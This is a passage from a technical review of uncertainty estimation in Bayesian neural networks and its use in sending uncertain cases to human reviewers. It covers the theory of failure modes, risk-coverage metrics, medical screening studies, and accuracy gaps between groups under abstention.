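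Their lemma concerns any such weight $w$, provided the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. If $W_{\text{rest}}$ stands for all the others, then

$$p(W \mid D) = p(W_{\text{rest}} \mid D)\; p(w)$$

The likelihood doesn't depend on $w$, so Bayes' rule only multiplies its prior by a constant. After training, $w$ still has its prior distribution.

This is harmless while the border stays black. Now suppose noise raises 100 dead pixels to 0.5 and the prior variance of each weight is 0.1. Each pixel adds $0.5^2 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ to the variance of a first-layer unit's input, so together they add 2.5, a standard deviation of about 1.6. This extra signal has nothing to do with which digit the image shows. (With a prior variance of 0.01, the value Izmailov and colleagues used for their main Gaussian priors, the same pixels would add 0.25.)

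Such random contributions average out in linear regression but not in a network, because the ReLU activation sets negative inputs to 0. Suppose the rest of the image brings a unit's input to exactly 0. The unit outputs 0 when the border is black, but with the added variance of 2.5, its output averages about 0.63 across the sampled networks, and this change passes to the later layers. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pulls unused weights to zero, so the border doesn't affect an ordinary network's output.

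Dead pixels are a special case of a fixed linear relation among the inputs, and any such relation leaves some combination of the weights at the prior. If two neighbouring pixels always had the same value in training, for example, the data would constrain the sum of their weights, but the difference would keep its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the same applies to relations among the pixels of the small patches that each filter covers. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise and the Bayesian one was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. The theory also explains why pixel noise does more harm than moving the whole digit sideways, because only the noise breaks the relations inside a patch.

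A 20-layer network sampled with HMC beat its ordinarily trained counterpart by more than five percentage points in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. But on the strongest "pixelate" corruption, which lowers the resolution, the HMC network was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

Those figures measure accuracy, and a classifier that often fails could still be good at detecting its own failures. Izmailov and colleagues reject this defence because good uncertainty estimates shouldn't be very high for images that are still easy to recognise. Using a smaller network, they also measured calibration and the probability given to the correct label. The Bayesian network did better than the ordinary one on both measures when averaged over the corruptions, but worse on both under the strongest pixelate and impulse-noise corruptions. Both measures mix accuracy with confidence, so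 neither directly shows whether wrong answers are more uncertain than correct ones, which is what matters for a review queue.

A network's uncertainty may still help detect unfamiliar inputs even when its accuracy is poor. In the earlier study of HMC by Izmailov and colleagues, the networks that were least accurate on corrupted images separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a deep ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised detector. With only 50 MNIST training images, HMC networks were right 53% of the time and ordinary ones 66%. Yet Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores were better than the corresponding ordinary ones at detecting out-of-distribution images when the networks had 5,000 training images or fewer.

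Approximations that need less computation than HMC mostly avoid the loss of accuracy. Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout stay close to ordinarily trained weights, which are near zero in the unused directions. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight can't represent most of the linear relations, but it reproduces the dead-pixel problem. On MNIST with added noise, Izmailov and colleagues measured 71% accuracy for ordinary training, 63% for variational inference and 43% for HMC.

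They also propose a prior with a small variance in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. For a convolutional network on noisy MNIST, it raised accuracy from 33% to 58%. By the linear argument, though, a large variance in those directions also produces the warning, so shrinking it protects the predictions but removes part of the warning.

### How the softmax can hide doubt

Even if the uncertainty grows correctly through every layer, the last step can make it disappear. This follows from the formulas for moment propagation, not from experiments.

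With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference $z$ between the two raw scores, called the logit. The probability of "cat" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. The method that Ahmed and colleagues use replaces the curve by its tangent, so the predicted variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \big(p(1-p)\big)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $p$ is the probability at the mean logit. The slope is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and almost zero near 0 and 1. A logit with mean 0 and variance 4 gives $0.25^2 \times 4 = 0.25$. A logit with mean 6 and variance 100 has a slope of about 0.0025, which gives about 0.0006.

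The second prediction looks very safe, but its logit has a standard deviation of 10 around a mean of 6. About 27% of the plausible networks therefore have a negative logit and would answer "dog". Averaging over the whole Gaussian, instead of using the tangent, gives the actual variance of the probability:

| Logit mean | Logit variance | Share of networks with a negative logit | Variance from the tangent | Actual variance |
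|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 0.25 | about 0.10 |
| 6 | 100 | 27% | 0.0006 | about 0.17 |

The tangent approximation ranks the two cases in the wrong order. With a limit of 0.01, the system would send the first case to a person and decide the second by itself, although the second has the larger spread. The stated probability doesn't help either, because this method computes it at the mean logit, which gives 0.998, while the average over the plausible networks is about 0.72.

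Methods that draw samples avoid this error. For some CIFAR-10 images in the HMC study, the samples moved back and forth between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0, so they clearly disagreed even though each network was saturated. Developers who use moment propagation could get some of the same protection by checking the logit's variance before the softmax. With training, the network may also output larger variances where it often errs, but not on kinds of image that are absent from the training data.

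### Far from the training data

The saturation problem gets worse with distance because, as Hein and colleagues proved, a ReLU network's confidence generally approaches 1 far from the data. Suppose that at distance $t$ the logit has mean $t$ and standard deviation $t$. Then 16% of plausible networks disagree with the majority at every distance, but the variance given by the tangent formula falls towards zero, from 0.039 at $t = 1$ to 0.0000002 at $t = 10$.

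Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the rise of confidence toward 1. Hein and colleagues contrast this behavior with that of a network whose units respond to how close an input is to stored training examples. When an input is far from all of these examples, every unit's response fades, the raw scores become equal, and each class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues also tried a non-Bayesian remedy, training the network to give low confidence on noise images, and this lowered its confidence on unrelated real images too.

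*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* shows how little Bayesian treatment it takes to remove the theoretical problem. The method puts a Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, on the weights of the last layer only. Write $\phi$ for the values that the last layer receives, often called features. For two classes, the averaged probability is approximately

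$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

The term $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ is the epistemic variance from linear regression, with features in place of raw inputs. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to distance. The numerator of $z$ and the square root in its denominator therefore do too, so $z$ levels off.

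In the earlier example, where the mean and standard deviation of the logit both equal $t$, the confidence levels off at about 0.83 as $t$ grows. If the standard deviation were only a fifth of the mean, it would level off at 0.9997. The theorem guarantees a limit below 1, but that limit can be far too high for the input to be sent for review.

Developers can lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs by choosing a larger prior variance, but this also lowers its confidence on ordinary inputs and can make it underconfident there. The correction never changes which of the two classes the network predicts, so accuracy stays the same. The proof covers only two classes, but experiments with more classes gave similar results.

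The guarantee also applies only at extreme distances, which most unfamiliar inputs don't reach. In the sleep-stage study by Sørensen and colleagues, a last-layer Bayesian network gave the same results as the ordinary one. The last layer receives only the features, so an unfamiliar image with features like those of a familiar one gets the same low variance. If the image activates the features only weakly, as Pearce and colleagues argue is common, the variance $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ shrinks too. Confidence may still be low in that case, but only because the logit is close to zero, which would lower the confidence of an ordinary softmax as well.

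### Between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can also lie between groups of training examples. For example, a classifier might be trained on tissue slides from two laboratories, one that stains them pale and one that stains them dark. A slide with a medium stain would be unfamiliar to it without being extreme.

In linear regression, the epistemic variance $x^\top \Sigma x$ is convex in $x$, so its value at a point between two inputs is never larger than the higher of its values at those inputs. This is correct for a straight line, because data at both ends also constrain the middle. A neural network's function can bend in the gap between the data, so low uncertainty there is much less justified.

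*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tests this directly by placing two clusters of training points at random in a five-dimensional space and measuring uncertainty along the line between them. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units. Exact inference, which is possible for an idealised version of such a network, gave higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference with independent Gaussians did not show this increase, and were often more confident in the gap than at the data.

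*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a version of the much older Laplace approximation did far better than variational inference in the gaps between regions of training data. It also found that the usual training and test splits of benchmark data don't properly test uncertainty in these gaps.

Researchers disagree about how far the failure extends. According to one theorem, under several conditions, the variance between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and that the same researchers proved that deeper networks escape the restriction. In its experiments, a network with three layers of 100 units became noticeably more uncertain in the gap, though less so than with HMC. Image classifiers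 are deep, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the shortfall against HMC suggests that depth solves only part of the problem.

### The prior decides what counts as unfamiliar

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) argues that even exact inference can leave uncertainty low on unfamiliar inputs, so better approximations may not fix the problem. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) develops the argument, starting with a model that contains just two possible functions, which differ everywhere. A few observations are enough to rule one of them out. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even in regions where it has never seen an input, so its uncertainty is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs although the inference is correct.

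Disagreement therefore requires a prior that allows many functions to agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior on the weights determine which functions are plausible. To study this without approximation errors, D'Angelo and Henning use the known result that a Bayesian network with a suitable prior becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions and allows exact inference for regression. Its kernel, a function $k(x, x')$, specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together.

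With the popular RBF kernel, this depends only on the distance between the inputs, relative to a length scale $l$:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

With $l = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and one training point, the epistemic variance is about 0.01 at that point, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. When there are more training points, the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the training data's density near the input. People tend to expect this behaviour from every Bayesian model. The variance has a ceiling, though, so inputs at distances of 3 and 300 look equally unfamiliar.

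The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network lacks the properties behind this result. Its variance differs across inputs even before training, and D'Angelo and Henning found no way to interpret the kernel as a measure of distance. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC, behaved much like the infinite ones. D'Angelo and Henning also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 examples to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This comparison of extremes is little evidence about the average case, but no single uncertainty threshold could have accepted that digit and rejected that picture of clothing.

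The prior on the weights also affects uncertainty. In a one-dimensional example, two priors fitted the data well with the same network but gave vastly different uncertainty away from the data. A developer couldn't have used test accuracy to choose between them.

Developers could choose a more suitable prior. A network with cosine activations has nearly the same kernel as the RBF model, and its uncertainty looks much the same on simple problems. But D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between variance and data density probably doesn't hold for high-dimensional inputs such as images. Other methods can build a chosen prior over functions into a network, but developers must specify in advance the region of inputs where the prior should hold, and they can't list the unfamiliar inputs.

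A prior that is good for prediction may be bad for warning of failures. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a repeating pattern with two priors, an RBF prior and one that favoured periodic functions. The periodic prior had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but it also continued the pattern confidently into regions without any data, where the RBF prior became uncertain. The training data can't show whether the pattern continues there. If it does, the confidence is justified and a warning would waste a reviewer's time, but if it doesn't, the model gives confident wrong answers.

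### Uncertainty against measured distance

In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) show how these effects can combine. They trained Bayesian encoders, which are networks that turn a stretch of measurements into a list of numbers for other models to use. They ran each input through an encoder with 50 different draws of the weights, measured how much the resulting numbers varied, and divided by the same measure for the encoder's own training source. A ratio above 1 means more uncertainty than on that source. They measured the distance between datasets by comparing simple statistics, such as the mean, the spread, and how closely successive values resemble each other.

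Across eight datasets, the rank correlation between distance and uncertainty was 0.93 for an encoder trained on the torque of a generator shaft, 0.81 for one trained on generator sound, and 0.91 for one trained on the oil temperature of a transformer. The detailed results for the torque and sound encoders are less orderly:

| Dataset | Torque encoder: distance | Torque encoder: ratio | Sound encoder: distance | Sound encoder: ratio |
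|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft torque at 45% power | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Generator sound | 1.06 | 3.18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Human motion | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Weather | 1.13 | 3.91 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Transformer oil temperature | 1.74 | 7.76 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Shaft torque at 10% power | 4.04 | 18.6 | 3.70 | 2.98 |
| Shaft torque at 90% power | 30.8 | 144 | 30.5 | 3.04 |
| Electricity consumption | 420 | 1,878 | 420 | 2.76 |

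For each of the three most distant datasets, the torque encoder's ratio is about 4.5 times the distance. This is expected from linear regression, where the square root of $x^\top \Sigma x$ grows in proportion to the size of the input. Input size may explain much of the correlation, because the distance measure also responds strongly to a signal's level and amplitude. The sound encoder's ratio levels off at about 3 and is roughly the same at a distance of 4 as at 420.

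For inputs closer to the training data, uncertainty no longer rises consistently with distance. Generator sound and human motion are equally far from the torque data, but the torque encoder's uncertainty triples on one and falls slightly on the other. The sound encoder is less uncertain about two unfamiliar datasets than about its own.

Toure and colleagues prove that uncertainty can fall this way even when the new inputs are the same size as the training inputs. In their example, the encoder multiplies uncertain weights together, so the spread of its output depends on both their size and their uncertainty. The new inputs pass through smaller, less uncertain weights, and the resulting uncertainty is exactly half that on the training inputs. They set those weights by hand, so the example doesn't explain what happened inside the sound encoder.

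These ratios are averages over 192 stretches of data, and they measure the encoder's uncertainty before any classifier or softmax is applied. With either encoder, a system that flagged every dataset with a ratio above 1 would have caught the electricity data but missed the human-motion recordings.

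## Using uncertainty to send cases to a person

Even a score that rises on only some unfamiliar inputs can prevent mistakes, provided that the system withholds enough of the wrong answers. The usual rule compares the uncertainty $u(x)$ for an input $x$ with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the predicted label} & \text{if } u(x) < \tau \\ \text{no decision; a person looks at the case} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

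The score can be predictive variance, entropy, or one minus the softmax confidence. Developers can fix the threshold in advance or learn it from data, and Ahmed and colleagues tried both.

### Measuring the trade-off

Withholding a decision is called abstention. Two numbers describe how the rule performs at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[u(x) < \tau], \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid u(x) < \tau]$$

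Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Neither number means much alone, because a classifier that decides only the few easiest cases may well have a selective accuracy of 100%. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* objects to studies that report only the improved accuracy after referral, since this leaves out the burden on the clinicians who handle the referred cases.

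The selective risk is the error rate on the decided cases, or one minus the selective accuracy. Plotting it at every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a classifier answers five cases, and its answers, from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If it decides only the first case, its risk is 0. Adding the others one at a time gives 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these five values, about 0.20, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage.

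The AUROC can also measure how well uncertainty ranks errors, by comparing wrong answers with correct ones instead of unfamiliar images with familiar ones. The five answers form six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The wrong answer is more uncertain in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Jaeger and colleagues warn against comparing methods by AUROC alone and recommend the AURC because it also penalises the mistakes themselves. Some methods change the classifier as well as its confidence score, and a method that adds easily spotted mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the classifier worse.

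The AURC has a flaw of its own, which is that it gives a very large weight to confident errors. If the first wrong answer in the example moves to the front of the list, the AURC jumps from 0.20 to 0.50. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the undetected errors by all cases, including those sent to a person. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, rises only from 0.12 to 0.20 in the example. It also has a simple formula in terms of the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for errors:

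$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For a classifier with 90% accuracy, this gives 0.05 if the uncertainty scores are random, 0.023 if the AUROC is 0.8, and 0.005 if the ranking is perfect.

### Ranking, calibration and the choice of threshold

For a review queue, the uncertainty scores only have to rank cases well. A clinic with time for 50 cases reviews the 50 most uncertain ones, and doubling or squaring every score would not change that list.

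Calibration matters when a developer wants to promise an error rate. If the classifier decides 100 cases with an average confidence of 0.97 and is well calibrated, it should make about three mistakes. If it is overconfident and only 90% of those answers are correct, it makes ten, even though the same cases go to a person.

Developers can measure the risk-coverage curve on labelled cases instead of relying on stated confidence. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use such a curve. A clinic can find the smallest share of patients it must refer to an expert to reach 95% accuracy, or the accuracy it can reach if its experts see at most 20% of patients. Both figures are reliable only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. After a shift, many ordinary cases may exceed the uncertainty threshold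 for referral, or errors may start to fall below it.

Breast screening in Britain provides a real example of a threshold that stopped fitting the data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016. On images from 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet it ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both periods. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

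That threshold applied to a score for suspected cancer, but an uncertainty threshold can drift in the same way. The researchers noticed the problem quickly because a recall rate can be measured without labels. A shift that lowered the uncertainty of wrong answers would be harder to notice, since it would shorten the review queue.

### What a shift does to the workload

Take 1,000 cases of which the classifier gets 10% wrong, and a flag that catches 80% of the errors but also 20% of the correct answers. Then suppose a shift raises the error rate to 40% while the flag keeps catching the same shares:

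| | 10% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| Correct answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 120 of 600 |
| Cases sent to review | 260 | 440 |
| Errors among the classifier's own decisions | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 80 of 560 (14.3%) |

Before the shift, 180 of the 260 reviews are needless. After it, a smaller share are needless, but reviewers have 69% more cases, and the error rate among the cases they don't review is more than five times as high. The flag still misses a fifth of the errors, but the classifier now makes four times as many.

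The reviewers may not have time for 440 cases. If they can still review only 260 and pick them at random from the flagged ones, they will see about 189 errors. The other 211 will be among the 740 cases that nobody reviews, giving those cases an error rate of 28.5%. Even if the reviewers picked only wrong answers, 140 errors would remain. A fixed threshold therefore creates more work for reviewers after a shift, and more errors get through if the number of reviews stays fixed.

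The starting figures in the example are fairly realistic. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* tested a system that uses retinal scans to judge how active a patient's macular degeneration is. The system made no recommendation when its estimated probability that the patient needed an eye injection was between 20% and 80%. This sent 89 of 412 examinations to a person, including 36 of the 61 errors (59%) and 53 of the 351 correct answers (15%). The error rate fell from 14.8% overall to 7.7% on the cases the system decided, though it still missed about a sixth of the positive cases in that group.

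After a shift, a classifier may have to send most cases to a person to reach acceptable accuracy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a change in image resolution left a classifier of gastrointestinal images with an accuracy of 68%. Its accuracy reached 85% only when it passed three quarters of the cases to a person, and it still found only 61% of the abnormalities in the quarter it kept.

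### Retinopathy screening, at home and abroad

The best-known early demonstration of uncertainty-based referral is *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017), which studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They trained networks on about 35,000 retinal photographs from a public competition and tested them on 53,576 others. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of predictions sampled with Monte Carlo dropout.

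When a network looked for mild or worse disease, its accuracy was about 87%. Referring the most uncertain 20% of images raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, while referring a random 20% made no difference. The AUC, which is the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, also improved:

| Test images | Disease to detect | No referral | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
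| Competition | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Competition | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Messidor is a separate collection of 1,200 images that the researchers hadn't used for training. The referrals also made medical sense. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the other images.

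Messidor came from a different source than the competition images, but the networks performed better on it. Their average uncertainty was also lower on Messidor, so it tracked the difficulty of the images rather than their origin. Uncertainty was poor at detecting images that were not of retinas. The networks were more uncertain on average about ordinary photographs from ImageNet, but they were just as uncertain about many retinal images, because there is no sharp boundary between healthy and diseased retinas. A separate model of the network's internal features distinguished the ImageNet photographs much more clearly.

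Leibig and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian treatment was necessary. When they used ordinary softmax uncertainty to choose which images to refer in detecting mild disease, referring up to about 30% of them worked worse than referring at random. Band and colleagues later used images from the same competition to detect moderate or worse disease with a larger network, and softmax uncertainty worked much better. Referring half the images cut the ordinary network's error rate from 11.4% to 4.1%. Monte Carlo dropout was more accurate throughout, and the same referral rate cut its error rate from 9.1% to 2.6%.

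Their main contribution was to test the same methods after two realistic shifts. In one, they trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of images referred. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy when it referred about half the images, and the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to match it. Some other Bayesian methods did worse than the ordinary network. Several, including variational inference with independent Gaussians, assigned low uncertainty to severe cases they missed, so a referral system would not send those patients to a doctor.

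The other shift was a change of country. The networks had learned from American images and now received 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment and visibly noisier. Without referral, the AUC was higher than on the American test images, so a standard evaluation would have found nothing wrong. Referral then made it fall for most methods:

| Method | AUC, no referral | AUC, 50% referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
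|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Variational inference | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

An AUC of 55% is close to guessing, so the ordinary network's disease score barely separated diseased eyes from healthy ones on the images about which it was most certain. Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, referring images by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. The accuracy figures support this for the ordinary network and nearly support it for dropout, but the deep ensemble's accuracy still rose by about five points when it referred half the images.

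Of these four methods, variational inference did best in India, but it was one of the methods that confidently missed severe disease in the other test. Monte Carlo dropout did better in that test but poorly in India. Neither method was reliable under both shifts, and a developer who tested only on American images would have chosen dropout.

### Referral in breast screening programmes

The largest deployment of confidence-based referral so far is in German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The system gives each examination a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It tags examinations with very low scores as normal, raises an alert for those with very high scores, and leaves the rest unmarked. It tagged 56.7% as normal and raised an alert for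 1.5%.

An earlier simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* suggested that this division of labour was important. The system alone was 2.6 percentage points less sensitive than a radiologist. When it decided only the clear cases and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination was 2.6 points more sensitive than the radiologist alone.

In the German study, radiologists who used the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. The study was observational, and the radiologists chose when to use the system. Some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal, so the researchers had to correct for the imbalance statistically. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers among the normal-tagged examinations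 in the AI group. The researchers later estimated that skipping the readings of normal-tagged examinations would have preserved most of the gain, but no one has tried this on the women in the study.

The system's confidence also comes from a single score, not from a distribution over weights. A Dutch study came closer to the Bayesian proposal by giving the model a separate measure of its uncertainty. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, the model's decision stood alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the examination when it was high. The researchers simulated this retrospectively on 41,469 examinations. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that recall and cancer detection stayed comparable to standard practice.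 In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, one of the researchers said it was too early to send women home without a radiologist's reading.

### What the reviewer adds

The workload example assumes that reviewers are always right, but they make mistakes too. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* simulated 1,000 predictions with 222 errors. A rule based almost entirely on confidence withheld 235 cases, of which 34.5% were wrong. If reviewers corrected 80% of the errors they saw, 157 errors remained across all 1,000 predictions. Had they reviewed 235 random cases instead, 180 would have remained. So most of the benefit came from having people check 235 cases, and choosing the uncertain ones prevented 23 more errors.

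A threshold also doesn't account for whether the reviewer will do better than the classifier. The cases a network is uncertain about may be just as hard for a doctor. An alternative called learning to defer trains the classifier with "pass to a person" as an extra answer, and some versions learn which cases people are more likely to get right. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) notes that researchers had studied learned deferral more widely than uncertainty thresholds as a way to choose which cases to send to a person, and that they didn't know how the two compared.

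People may also behave differently once they know that a machine has abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, using a system that could suggest several diagnoses and withhold some of them. Withholding predictions partly undid the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But the clinicians missed more conditions, and treated fewer patients who needed it, than when they worked without any AI. They may have taken a withheld diagnosis as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The effect appeared in clinicians who were new to AI but not in experienced users, so training might reduce it. Because withholding bad predictions did help, *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) goes too far when it argues that deferral only moves errors from one place to another.

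Low uncertainty also influences people. When Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues showed cancer specialists a map of a model's uncertainty, the specialists worked faster but were less likely to edit the areas marked as certain (*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*). This saves time if the model is right about those areas. After a shift like the one from America to India, the map would discourage specialists from checking the most dangerous errors.

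To limit such reliance, the German system shows its alert only after a radiologist has judged the examination normal. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of the 2,233 cases where they saw an alert, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It isn't yet known how many of the rejected alerts were also for cancers.

A British study with long follow-up shows that reviewers can miss cancers by rejecting a machine's warning. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of the two usual readers with AI in the records of about 45,600 women. Pairs of specialists then settled disputed cases. They removed most of the false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had also missed the cancer in 80 of these women. The specialists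 had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location. Replacing a reader also increased disputes by 53%, although total reading time fell by an estimated 40%.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering it for a minority. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which networks learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who most need a diagnosis.

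Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy did much worse. On a task of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the network abstained more. On a task about pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results with Monte Carlo dropout were similar.

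Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold $t$ on confidence, the system abstains on margins between $-t$ and $t$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the selective accuracy for that group is

$$A(t) = \frac{1-F(t)}{F(-t) + 1 - F(t)}$$

Suppose the margins in two groups are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 1 for the majority group and −0.5 for the minority group, which makes up 10% of the cases.

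| | Accuracy, no abstention | Accuracy, $t = 1$ | Coverage, $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Everyone | 79% | 90% | 51% |

Abstention removes answers with margins near zero, which include most of the minority group's correct answers, leaving that group with mainly confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Even when abstention raises every group's accuracy, it can widen the gap between groups. If the worse group's margin distribution is the other group's shifted downwards, and its shape meets a mild condition, the worse group would do at least as well with abstentions spread evenly, without regard to group.

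They found that training the network to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss partly fixed the problem. This brought the groups' accuracies close together before any abstention, and abstention then improved all of them. This training method requires a group label for every training example, which developers often don't have.

The same problem can affect rare diseases. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López (2026) found that abstention could substantially worsen the detection of conditions in intensive care patients. This happened because the models were often uncertain about correct predictions and certain about wrong ones, especially for under-represented conditions, which standard overall scores did not show.

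Abstention rates don't always differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict students' answers to mathematics questions, with a threshold that withheld 20% of predictions. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older students' questions were harder. However, two groups can have the same abstention rate even if a model makes many more confident errors on one than on the other.

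Being sent to review can itself put people at a disadvantage. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider a lender whose model is more uncertain about applicants from groups with thin credit histories. Those applicants wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers, who can't predict repayment any better than the model can. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. They prefer a system that always shows the prediction and adds a warning when it is uncertain. They think this is easier to defend legally, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

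## A test on noisy and attacked medical images

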